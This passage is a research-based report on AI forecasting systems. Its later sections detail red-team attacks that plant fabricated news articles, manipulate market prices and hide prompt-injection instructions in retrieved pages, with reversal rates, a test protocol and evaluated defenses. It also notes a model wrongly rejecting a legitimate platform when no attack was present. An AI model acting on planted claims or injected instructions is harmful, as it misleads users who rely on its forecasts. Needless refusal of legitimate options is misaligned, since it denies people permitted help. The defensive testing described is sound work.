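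Untrained models mostly stopped improving after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that they often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues then trained three models in two ways, either on the correct recommendations or on those of the Bayesian program, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Guessing would score 33%.

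| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program reached 81%. Its guesses made better training material than the correct answers, probably because each guess matches the evidence available at the time. The correct answer in round one depends on preferences nobody could have inferred yet, so a model trained to copy it learns to be certain too early. Training on the program's guesses also improved performance on hotel recommendations and online shopping.

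In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The one trained on Bayesian guesses made the ideal choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Its uncertainty also followed the ideal program's more closely (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30), and changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect its accuracy. This matters for a running forecast because the same facts should lead to the same probability in any order. The researchers could also read approximately Bayesian beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity, so the training had changed more than the final answers.

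This method needs a program that supplies the right update, and no such program exists for treaty talks. Real forecasting questions provide only outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early method in which a model produced pairs of forecasts for resolved Polymarket questions and was trained to prefer the one closer to the outcome. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. The ranking doesn't reflect how much better one forecast was than the other. When the true probability is 20%, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 20% four times out of five, so this training could reward overconfidence.

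Using the Brier score as the reward avoids that problem, because the score is strictly proper. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used this reward to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The model ran its own searches during training, so the reward could improve its searching as well as its final judgement. On 265 test questions it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score (lower is better). *FutureWorld* (2026) extends the idea to questions that are still open, training the model on each outcome once it is known.

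A reward based on the final forecast does not show which step was wrong. An agent that over-reacts at step 3 and corrects itself at step 6 gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. Training on outcomes can therefore improve accuracy while leaving errors in individual updates.

Training may also improve some parts of the process more than others. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separated choosing what evidence to collect from combining the evidence already collected. Longer reasoning improved the combining greatly but the choosing only modestly, so an agent that reasons at length may still run the wrong searches.

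### Following events for three months

The experiments so far cover a few minutes of work on each question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a much longer period by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Each simulated day, new articles entered a searchable archive and some of the 330 questions resolved. The agents decided which forecasts to revise and when. They had to come up with their own possible answers to questions such as who would become Nepal's prime minister, and give each answer a probability. The score was 1 for complete confidence in the right answer, 0 for no forecast, and −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

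GPT-5.5 did best, ranking the right answer first on 25% of questions by the end. On the Nepal question, its revisions followed Polymarket's with a slight delay. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding new articles after the first day, the model's final accuracy fell to 18%. It still kept revising its forecasts, mostly increasing its confidence in its existing answers, until its average score fell below zero. This resembles the belief entrenchment described earlier, and it shows that running a system daily can be enough to make its forecasts overconfident.

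In the clearest test of anchoring, the researchers replaced each agent's initial forecasts with those of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved over the three months, but none got back to zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the system told them how badly their forecasts were scoring as questions resolved.

The prompt may have caused some of this, because in this experiment it told agents not to forecast a question again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. Like advice to make small updates, that instruction keeps bad forecasts in place as well as good ones.

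In a second comparison, GPT-5.5 forecast each question one day before resolution, with all the news up to then and no earlier forecast. Its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%, but its Brier-based score did not clearly improve, apparently because it distributed its probabilities badly among the possible answers. It also had a separate prompt for each question, while the daily agent had to divide its attention among hundreds, so the gain in accuracy cannot all be due to the missing anchor.

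Starting afresh every day would also be a mistake, because agents without a memory did worse than agents with one. When a search returned weak or old articles, an agent with notes often kept a reasonable forecast, while one without them worked the forecast out again and moved too far towards an unsupported answer. But agents with notes sometimes treated their earlier reasoning and lessons as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes.

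### Rules for a running forecast

These results support keeping the evidence from day to day while regularly testing the forecast. No experiment has compared complete sets of rules, so the rules below are a starting point for a developer's own tests.

The system should keep a list of the facts behind its forecast, separate from its conclusions, with the date and original source of each fact. When a search returns an article, the system should first check whether the fact it reports is already on the list. If it is, the forecast should stay the same. This prevents the system from raising its forecast each time it finds the same old report.

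If there are no new facts, the system should carry the old number forward and adjust it only for the time that has passed. For an event that could happen on any day with about the same risk, the adjustment is

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability)^(time left now / time left then)

In the earlier example of the minister, this formula lowers the forecast to 18.2% after one week. It does not apply to events with a fixed date, such as an election, where a quiet week may mean nothing. Asking the model to reconsider the same evidence is likely to add only random variation or unjustified confidence.

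When there is a new fact, the system can run five forecasts with it and five without it, on otherwise identical input. It then adds the difference between the two averages, in log odds, to the forecast carried over from the previous step. If single runs have a random error of five points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about three points, so a difference of less than six points could easily be due to chance. The system should not discard small effects, though, because ten minor developments can add up to a major one. It can save the facts and test them together a few days later.

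A fresh start means new searches and a new forecast by runs that cannot see the old number, the old reasoning or one another's answers. In FutureSim, copies of an agent that could see their combined forecast converged, while independent copies drifted apart, so agreement between runs that share their answers says little about whether they are right. Three situations call for a fresh start:

- A decisive event has happened, such as a resignation, a ruling or a signed agreement.
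- One of the main reasons for the old forecast has turned out to be false, or nobody can say what the reasons were.
- A set period has passed, for example a week, or the deadline is about to arrive.

If the fresh forecast is within about six points of the carried one, the system should keep the carried one. If the gap is larger, it should compare the facts behind the two. If the fresh runs missed a fact on the list, the system should add it to their input and run them again. If the fresh runs found a decisive fact that the list lacks, or the carried forecast rested on a mistake, the system should switch to the fresh forecast. If the facts are the same and the gap remains after more runs, averaging the two forecasts is a reasonable compromise.

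The developer should save both series of forecasts and score them as questions resolve. If the fresh forecasts are reliably better, the system is relying on old forecasts for too long and should start afresh more often. If the carried-forward forecasts are better, the fresh runs are probably missing evidence preserved in the list.

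## Testing the system with fabricated news

Almost anyone can publish an article that a forecasting system might find. Search services index paid press-release wires, republished feeds and little-known sites along with major newspapers. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites a fake 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

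Their paper tests the weakest attacker who could exploit this. The attacker knows the forecasting question and can publish a false article, but cannot see or change the model, the search tool or the search queries, and gets no feedback from the system.

### The experiment

Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases. The second group came from ForecastBench and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. For each question, they chose which way an attacker would try to push the forecast and prepared one article about an invented event. The systems searched private archives of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date, so no false story reached the public.

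The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, though not every model took every test. The simplest forecasters searched once and read five passages. The two most elaborate were rebuilt versions of leading systems:

- **AIA Forecaster:** Ten agents each run up to six searches and make a forecast. A supervising model then looks into their disagreements, and replaces their average only if it is highly confident.
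- **xAI's Grok system:** The model searches and forecasts eight times, and the system averages the results. xAI described this design to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

In one condition, the researchers placed the false article at the top of what the system read, which shows how the system responds to it. In the other, they added the article to the archive and let the system search as usual, which also shows how often the system finds it.

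The main measure is reversal, the percentage of forecasts initially opposing the article's direction that switch to match it. A share-price forecast reverses when it changes between a rise and a fall, and a yes-or-no forecast reverses when its probability crosses 50%.

### When the system reads the article

The table shows results for the simple forecasters when the researchers put the article in the input. A decision is what a user would conclude from the forecast. For a share price, the decision is up, down or a change too small to act on, and for the other questions it is yes or no.

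| | Share prices | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts reversed, false article | 82% | 74% |
| Forecasts reversed, no article | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed, false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed, genuine article | 22% | 17% |

The "no article" row gives the noise floor, the changes that occur by chance. It is higher for share prices because many predicted returns are close to zero, where a small random change can switch the sign.

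All the models followed the false article most of the time. On share prices, they reversed between 75% (Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash) and 97% (Grok 4.20) of their forecasts. On the other questions, the four models tested reversed between 73% and 77%. The rate varied more by subject, from 88% for politics and 83% for economic releases to 51% for sports. The sports rate may be lower because one report about a team is seldom enough to change the favourite.

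The fabricated article had less effect on longer-term forecasts. On ForecastBench questions about 37 companies' shares, it reversed 72% of the simple forecasters' seven-day forecasts and 54% of their 30-day ones. For the Grok system, the figures were 95% and 39%. A developer whose users act on short-term forecasts should therefore test those separately.

The genuine articles served as a control. Each came from the same two weeks of news, and the system had not found it in its own search. They changed about a third as many decisions as the false ones, so most of the effect does not come from just adding a document. The false articles reported major events that bore directly on the question, while the genuine ones were whatever else was in the archive. A genuine report of an equally important event might have moved the forecasts just as far, so the comparison does not show that models respond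 more strongly to false news than to true news.

A system can also respond strongly to a false article without making an updating error. In the treaty example, 60% of successful negotiations and 20% of failed ones produce a genuine report of extended talks. Suppose someone also plants a false report in a tenth of the negotiations that have no genuine one, regardless of outcome. Reports then appear in 64% of successes and 28% of failures, so the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 2.3 and the correct forecast from 43% to 36%. If someone plants a report in half of those negotiations, the correct forecast drops to 25%.

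The right discount therefore depends on how common planted stories are, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment does show that a false report can have nearly as much effect as a true one unless the system checks whether the event happened.

### When the system has to find the article

The next table shows how often each system found the false article in its own search and how many opposing forecasts reversed. The reversal figures include runs that did not find the article.

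| Questions | One search: found | One search: reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | AIA Forecaster: reversed | Grok system: found | Grok system: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

The two systems that make many searches found the article in about 90% of runs. Their agents phrase queries differently, so one of them usually finds what a single search would miss. Searching this thoroughly makes the systems accurate in normal use, but it also exposes them to false news.

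The two 33% figures for share prices have different causes. The single-search system seldom found the article, and a fifth of its opposing forecasts reversed even when it had not found the article, so much of its 33% is due to chance. The AIA Forecaster averages ten forecasts, which reduces chance reversals, so most of its 33% probably comes from the article.

For the single-search system, a simple sum separates the two effects:

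expected reversal = share found × reversal when read + share not found × noise floor

On politics questions, this gives 0.33 × 88% + 0.67 × 5% = 32%, close to the 31% that Zhang and Stadie measured. A developer can use the same calculation to tell whether a system resisted a false article or failed to find it.

For the systems with many searches, "found" means that at least one agent or run read the article. The others may not have seen it, so averaging diluted its effect. When the article was placed in every agent's first search result, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the share-price forecasts that had disagreed with the article, compared with 80% for the simple forecasters. Most of this difference came from each agent reading about 22 passages instead of five, and averaging the ten agents added little.

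Dilution depends heavily on the model. With Grok 4.20, both elaborate systems reversed more than 90% of opposing share-price forecasts. With the Gemini, GPT and GLM models, they reversed 54% and 60%. In one Grok run, the system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days, then predicted a 2.4% fall after its search found a false report of a $2.5 billion fine.

The 90% figure may not hold on the live web, where a false article competes with far more genuine coverage than in the test archives, which had only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each. Even in these archives, searches found the false article only 5% of the time for questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. When the researchers placed the article in the input, it still reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on these questions.

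### Why the models follow a false article

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. The events happened after the models' training data ended, so true reports looked as unfamiliar as invented ones.

If one article in a hundred were false, about 98% of the flagged articles would be genuine, so a flag is a poor reason to reject an article. The models did much better at comparing passages. When told that exactly one of five was false, they identified it 94% of the time. A real system's prompt cannot include that hint, because its operators do not know beforehand whether any of the articles are false.

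A judge model reviewed the reasoning written at the forecasting step. It found that the false event was a stated reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, 77% of the AIA agents' forecasts and 80% of the Grok runs. It found doubts about whether the event had happened in only 4% to 6% of the explanations.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor was the part of either system most likely to catch the problem. *AIA Forecaster* explains that the supervisor's extra searches often check facts that the agents have asserted. In 29% of runs in the attack tests, its reasoning noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But in the 300 runs where the article was placed in the input, it replaced the agents' average only 10 times. In the 180 runs where the system searched for itself, the supervisor intervened 15 times. In 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the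 false article, which its own searches had found each time.

A reviewer can often see from the written reasoning that a forecast depends on a doubtful event, but the forecast may depend on one even when the reasoning doesn't show it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this on a small forecasting model. When the researchers inserted false evidence, the reasoning failed to show its influence in only 2.9% of cases. When they instead removed an influential source, the reasoning stayed the same in 23% of the cases where the forecast changed substantially. Reviewers should therefore also remove the suspect article and run the forecast again.

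### Two false articles that disagree

An attacker may only want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 share-price questions, using pairs of false articles that pointed in opposite directions. A cautious forecaster would presumably stay near its original answer or move closer to zero.

The simple forecasters did the opposite. Without false articles, 68% of their predicted moves were too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one false article and 31% with two that disagreed. With both articles, the typical predicted move was 1.9 times as large as without them. Its direction matched the first article 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

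In one example, GLM-5.3 Flash initially predicted that Texas Instruments' shares would rise 0.6%. It then read two false reports, one about a large supply contract with Apple and the other about a government lawsuit. It predicted a 4.0% rise when the contract report came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit report came first. The effect of order was smaller across all the questions, with forecasts following an article only about nine percentage points more often when it came first.

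The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of the 614 explanations they wrote after reading both articles, but none was hesitant about the direction. The AIA Forecaster's agents often chose different sides, so their differences partly cancelled out in the average, but its forecasts were still less cautious than they had been without false news.

These forecasters had to give a single number, so they could show caution only by moving it towards zero. A system that also reports a range might express its uncertainty better. The experiment did not test this, nor did it repeat the two-article attack on yes-or-no questions.

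### Small models and repeated articles

Lu and Zhang ran a similar attack on the small Qwen and Hermes forecasters described earlier, with the same questions and news archive.

In the basic Qwen system, which had no base-rate prompt, one false article supporting "yes" was enough to raise 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Three articles reversed 70% of them, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%, so the first article accounted for most of the reversals. On the question of whether the company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, five false articles raised the forecast from 15% to 95%.

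Lu and Zhang also ran two controls. Simply rerunning the system reversed 12% of forecasts. Adding five invented articles intended to be balanced moved 30% of forecasts from below 50% to above it. Subtracting that 30% from the 74% leaves 44 percentage points for the effect of the false claims.

The balanced articles were not fully neutral, so the subtraction may be too large. The article printed for the Tether question reported invented subpoenas and a shortfall in the company's reserves, both of which would make insolvency more likely. A genuine article is a better placebo because it adds no false facts, though a tester still has to check whether it makes the outcome more or less likely.

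The version of Qwen with the base-rate prompt and stricter filter was more accurate than the basic version in normal use but no more resistant to false articles. Five false articles reversed 77% of its forecasts. The relevance filter rated false articles 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the false articles closely matched the question. On average, 3.7 of the five documents this version could keep were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the basic version.

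Changing the publisher's name made almost no difference to the forecasts. The same articles raised them by 21 to 22 points whether they were attributed to a major news agency, an obscure site or an outlet that was common in the archive. This fits the earlier finding that models barely distinguish reliable from unreliable news sites. But the forecasting model may simply not have seen the publisher's name, because it read summaries of the articles and the instructions for writing them did not ask for the name. A developer should check that the summaries name the publisher before concluding that a model ignores it.

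### Why average accuracy hides the harm

An attack can change most of a system's forecasts without lowering its average accuracy. Zhang and Stadie measured how often the simple forecasters correctly predicted whether a share would rise or fall.

| Questions | Correct without the article | Correct with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article's direction was wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction was right | 46% | 86% |
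| All | 48% | 52% |

The attacker did not know which way the shares would move and was right about half the time, so the losses and gains in accuracy cancelled out. The small rise in the overall figure could be due to chance. On ForecastBench's share-price questions, accuracy likewise fell by 25 points when the article was wrong and rose by 29 when it was right.

The attacked system's accuracy now depends mainly on the attacker's own accuracy, *r*:

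accuracy under attack = *r* × 86% + (1 − *r*) × 15%

With *r* at 52%, the system's accuracy is also 52%. A user who trades on these forecasts is in effect making the attacker's bets, and can't tell this from the system's track record. If the attacker were right only 30% of the time, accuracy would fall to 36%, and the developer would be more likely to notice.

False news can improve a system's score. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, 85% of the questions resolved "no", and the basic Qwen system's forecasts were much too high to begin with. Adding five false articles supporting "no" improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217, while adding five supporting "yes" worsened it to 0.451. A test should therefore report results separately by which answer the articles supported and by whether that answer turned out to be right.

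Monitoring accuracy after launch is less useful because the developer does not know which articles are false or what the attacker wants. The developer can learn more by recording which article caused each large update and checking the events it reports.

### Manipulated market prices

Comparing forecasts with a market price can expose some of these errors. The market put Tether's chance of insolvency at 9% when the attacked system forecast 95%. Cassi's system makes this comparison on market questions and has a model review any large disagreement, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to Bastani and colleagues. But outsiders can also move a market price by trading, and the review may then make a good forecast worse by shifting it towards the distorted price.

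Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. They randomly assigned 817 markets to a trade that raised the price by five percentage points, a trade that lowered it by five, or no trade. This created a ten-point gap between the average prices in the raised and lowered groups.

| Time after the trades | Remaining gap |
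|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Markets with more traders recovered faster, losing 33% of the effect in a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus lost 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Traders may correct a price more readily when they can see an independent estimate.

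The experiment left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so it provides little evidence about large ones. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, at an average cost of about $16. Prices again recovered only partly during the week.

Large markets cost more to move. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* that, in markets where they could measure the effect of trading, a five-point move typically goes with about $22,000 of net buying or selling. A manipulator's real cost could be much lower, because they can later sell what they bought.

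A manipulated price can also reach a forecasting system through the news. Ibrahim and Zaki found that articles quoted a market's odds about a third more often than usual after a sharp price move backed by one-sided trading. The same real event may have caused both the trading and the coverage, so this is not evidence that manipulators got their prices into the news. But a system that reads both the price and an article quoting it could count that price twice.

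If a trader moves the market price by five points, a system that combines the price with its own forecast, giving the price a weight of 0.67, moves by only about 3.4 points. That is much less than the 13 points that one false article added to the basic Qwen system's average forecast. A wealthy trader could move the price further, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence that market prices are accurate comes from markets with strict limits on how much one person can bet.

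Some traders change the outcome itself. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher after five minutes. Shortly before some contracts closed, large orders on a Bitcoin exchange briefly moved the price that decided the result. When such a push went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A forecaster with a sound view of Bitcoin could therefore be badly wrong about the contract. The pattern largely disappeared after Polymarket began using the average price over the last 60 seconds.

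### A test protocol

The test compares four versions of each forecast: a clean run, a rerun, a run with a placebo article and a run with a false one.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Rerun and clean run | The noise floor |
| Placebo and rerun | The effect of adding any document |
| False article and placebo | The effect of the false claim |
| Article placed and article left to be found | How far the system's own search limits the effect |

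1. Use a private archive and a separate copy of the system. Never publish the false articles, and keep them out of the live system's memory, where it could save an invented event as a fact.
2. Choose resolved questions whose outcomes the model cannot know from training. Pick each false article's direction at random before seeing any forecasts, and include several subjects and time horizons.
3. Make the clean run and the rerun with identical inputs. If the live system averages several runs, do the same here.
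4. Place a genuine article on the same topic at the top of the input, without changing the total number of articles. Then replace it with the false one.
5. Repeat the test with each article in the archive instead of the input. Record which agents read it, and calculate reversal separately for runs that found it and runs that did not.
6. Add genuine reports of decisive events to some questions. A system that ignores all news would resist every false article but would be useless as a forecaster.
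7. If the system uses market prices, raise and lower the saved price by 5 and 20 points, and measure how much of each change reaches the final forecast.
8. Score the results against the outcomes, separately for false articles that pointed the right way and the wrong way.

Reversal alone is too crude a measure for yes-or-no questions. A move from 49% to 51% counts as a reversal, but a move from 5% to 45% does not, even though the odds rise more than fifteenfold. The developer should therefore also report the average change in log odds towards the article's side, minus the average change on the rerun.

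If each fabricated article's direction is random, only about half the forecasts will oppose the article. With 100 opposing forecasts on separate questions, a reversal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Testing five models on the same 100 questions does not give 500 independent results, because all five read the same articles.

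## Protecting the system against planted information

A developer can screen articles before the model reads them, limit how many of the system's runs receive any one article, or check large changes in a forecast before anyone acts on them. These protections also affect the system when nobody is attacking it, so a test has to measure how much genuine news they lose as well as how many false articles they stop.

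The best measurements of how well protections work come from the two attack studies in the previous section. Lu and Zhang tested protections on their basic Qwen2.5-7B forecaster, and Zhang and Stadie tested theirs on share-price questions with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

### Approved publishers

An allow-list admits articles only from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive. When five false articles came from unknown publishers, the reversal rate fell from 74% to 14%, about what chance alone would produce. When the same articles carried the name of an approved publisher, the reversal rate was 77%.

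In an archive gathered from the web, the publisher's name comes from the page itself, where anyone can fake it. An allow-list of publishers therefore needs proof of origin, such as a digitally signed news feed or a check of the web domain that served the article.

An article can be false even when its origin is verified. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would admit paid press-release wires. They also cite a 2015 case in which someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. Avon's shares rose 20% that day. A developer should therefore approve a publisher's news reports separately from the press releases and filings it carries.

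When there was no attack, the allow-list left the Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.248 compared with 0.250. However, this forecaster did better with no news at all, so losing articles could hardly make it worse. A stronger model might lose more accuracy, especially on questions where a local paper or a specialist site reports first.

### Filters on predictable text

Language models tend to choose likely words, so another model can easily predict the text they write. Perplexity measures this and is lower for more predictable text. Lu and Zhang's false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that removed 5% of genuine articles also removed every false one, or 92% of them when a different model calculated perplexity.

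The filter caught only 31% of less predictable false articles, and 67% of forecasts still reversed. Zhang and Stadie also ran a detector of machine-written text on their articles for prediction-market questions, and 226 of 230 scored within the range of genuine news. Predictability also has no direct connection with truth, so the filter could remove an accurate report that a newsroom drafted with AI and keep a lie that a person wrote. A low score is worth recording but is a poor reason to delete an article.

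### A model that judges each passage

Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model read each retrieved passage separately and classify it as fabricated or not. The program deleted the flagged passages, and the model forecast from the rest. This cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without any false article. On ForecastBench's share-price questions, it also eliminated the 25-point loss of accuracy caused by false articles that supported the wrong answer.

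The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles but also 34% of the genuine passages. It removed 47% of recent genuine articles about the question, which are the ones a forecaster most needs. Subtler falsehoods reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter, which removed only 35% of them.

In ordinary use, fabricated passages are rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is fabricated.

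| | Fabricated | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found | 1 | 999 |
| Passages removed | 1 | 342 |
| Passages kept | 0 | 657 |

Only one of the 343 removed passages, or about 0.3%, is fabricated. For half of the removed passages to be fabricated, the filter could remove only one genuine passage in 1,000.

When a question is under attack, however, and one of five passages is fabricated, the filter removes that passage along with an average of 1.4 genuine ones, so about 42% of the passages it removes are fabricated. A flag roughly triples the odds that a passage is fabricated on any question, which is enough reason to look for confirmation.

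### Separate forecasts combined by the median

The system can also keep any one article from reaching most of its runs. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced this approach for question answering. Its system answers separately from each document and then combines the answers, which lowered the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Zhang and Stadie adapted the idea to forecasting by dividing their archive into eight parts. Each of eight runs searched only its own part, and the system reported the median forecast. The table shows why the median helps, using hypothetical runs that forecast 20% normally and 80% after reading a false article.

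| Runs that read a false article | Average of eight runs | Median of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 80% |

The median of the runs' forecasts protects against false articles only while they reach a minority of runs. Once they reach a majority, the median does worse than the average because it discards the unaffected forecasts as outliers. Real runs also differ from one another, so even a few affected runs move the median slightly.

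Partitioning cut reversal from 82% to 14% under the conditions most favourable to it, with the false article in the input of all eight unprotected runs but only one of the protected runs. When both systems searched for themselves, one false article reversed 20% of opposing forecasts without partitioning and 15% with it. With four false articles, the figures were 33% and 38%, so partitioning no longer helped. Partitioning also weakened the system's response to a recent genuine article by about a third.

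Lu and Zhang tested the remedy for repetitive news described earlier, which is to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. With one false article, this cut the reversal rate from 56% to 18%. With five, it cut the rate only from 74% to 52%, because five of the roughly seven forecasts then came from false articles.

### The judge and the partitions together

Zhang and Stadie also combined the two protections by having each of the eight runs judge its own five passages before forecasting. The table shows how often forecasts reversed when the systems did their own searches. Rerunning the eight-run system without a false article reversed 9% of forecasts.

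| False articles in the archive | Partitions only | Partitions and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented story | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented stories | 38% | 11% |
| 4 subtler falsehoods | 17% | 7% |
| 16 subtler falsehoods | 26% | 18% |

The combination held against four articles of either kind but failed against sixteen. The researchers had defined failure beforehand as a clear rise of at least 10 points over the result with four articles. The rise was 11 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 20, on only 42 questions. Even against sixteen articles, the combination was probably better than no protection.

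The drawback of a defense is that it also changes decisions when there is no attack, though some of these would change anyway if the system ran again.

| Protection | Decisions changed by the protection | Decisions changed by a plain rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 27% | 18% | 9 points |
| Partitions | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| Both | 29% | 9% | 20 points |

The judge changes more decisions than partitioning does, but it was tested on a single-run forecaster, whose decisions vary more by chance. After allowing for this variation, partitioning has the larger effect.

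The combination also discards 39% of the genuine passages it reads, and the share of forecasts too close to zero to act on rises from 62% to 76%. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from either protection alone, though their test could have missed a loss of a few points.

Each forecast needs 48 model calls, 40 to judge passages and eight to forecast, compared with one for the simplest forecaster. That may be affordable, since leading systems already make many calls. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster cost $0.26 per forecast in these experiments, and the simplest forecasters cost $0.003. For a system that already makes many calls, the lost news is probably a more serious problem than the extra calls.

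### When the system searches the open web

A developer who partitions an archive must assign every document to a part before any search is run. This isn't possible with a web search service, because the provider owns the index. The service returns its highest-ranked results, so eight runs with similar queries may all receive the same false article. A developer could instead assign web domains to different runs and have each run discard results from the others' domains. Zhang and Stadie list this kind of isolation by source among the controls they did not test.

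*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a protection that works on ordinary search results. A model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible, preferring higher-ranked documents to break ties. The final answer uses only those documents.

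They tested it on factual questions with ten documents, one of which contained instructions meant to control the model. With GPT-4o-mini on one set of news questions, accuracy without an attack was 76% with the protection and 77% without it. When the top-ranked document contained the planted instructions, accuracy was 70% with the protection and 49% without it.

These results may not carry over to forecasting. Genuine documents usually agree about a settled fact, but a decisive new report often contradicts everything published before it. If nine articles describe treaty talks as going well and a tenth reports this morning's walkout, the largest set of articles that agree with each other leaves out the walkout. A developer who tries this method should compare only articles published after the reported event.

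### Robustness and responsiveness

True stories often start as a single unconfirmed report, so protections that weaken the response to false news usually weaken the response to true news too. In a partitioned archive, for example, a genuine scoop reaches one run in eight, just as a false article does, and the median forecast barely moves until other publishers report the story.

The treaty example shows how common false reports must be before ignoring them pays. The correct forecast is 43% if the talks have been extended and 11% if they have not. A system that believes every report goes to 43%, while one that ignores unconfirmed reports stays at 20%. If a share *f* of such reports is false, the correct forecast is

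43% − *f* × 32 points

This is closer to 43% than to 20% unless more than about 36% of the reports are false. Believing unconfirmed reports therefore usually gives better average accuracy. But attackers are most likely to target questions where a wrong forecast would do serious harm, so strong protections make more sense for a few high-stakes questions than for every question the system answers.

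Models can also reject legitimate information. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false web pages for 13 models that were recommending products and services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's choice in the main test, but in a separate test about software add-ons, it rejected a legitimate platform in eight of ten cases that involved no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

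### Instructions hidden in retrieved pages

A retrieved page can contain instructions for the model as well as false claims. In Chen and colleagues' main test, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, while several planted pages that appeared to agree with each other succeeded 25% to 37% of the time. For current models, false evidence therefore seems to be the bigger danger. A defensive prompt based on published security guidance made the attacks succeed less often but did not stop them entirely.

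Persistent attackers have more success with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which few real attackers can, and the tasks involved coding and using software tools rather than forecasting.

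Zhang and Stadie note that Microsoft and NVIDIA sell filters that scan retrieved documents for hidden instructions. These products do not check whether a news story is true. A developer can also reduce each page to the text a human visitor would see, then have a model without tools or memory access extract the dated claims. The forecasting model reads those claims instead of the page. This limits the damage a hidden instruction can do, but a false claim still gets through.

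### Counting sources instead of articles

Lu and Zhang suggest requiring confirmation from independent sources, as do Zhang and Stadie. Neither team tested this, but other experiments show why a system should count sources rather than articles.

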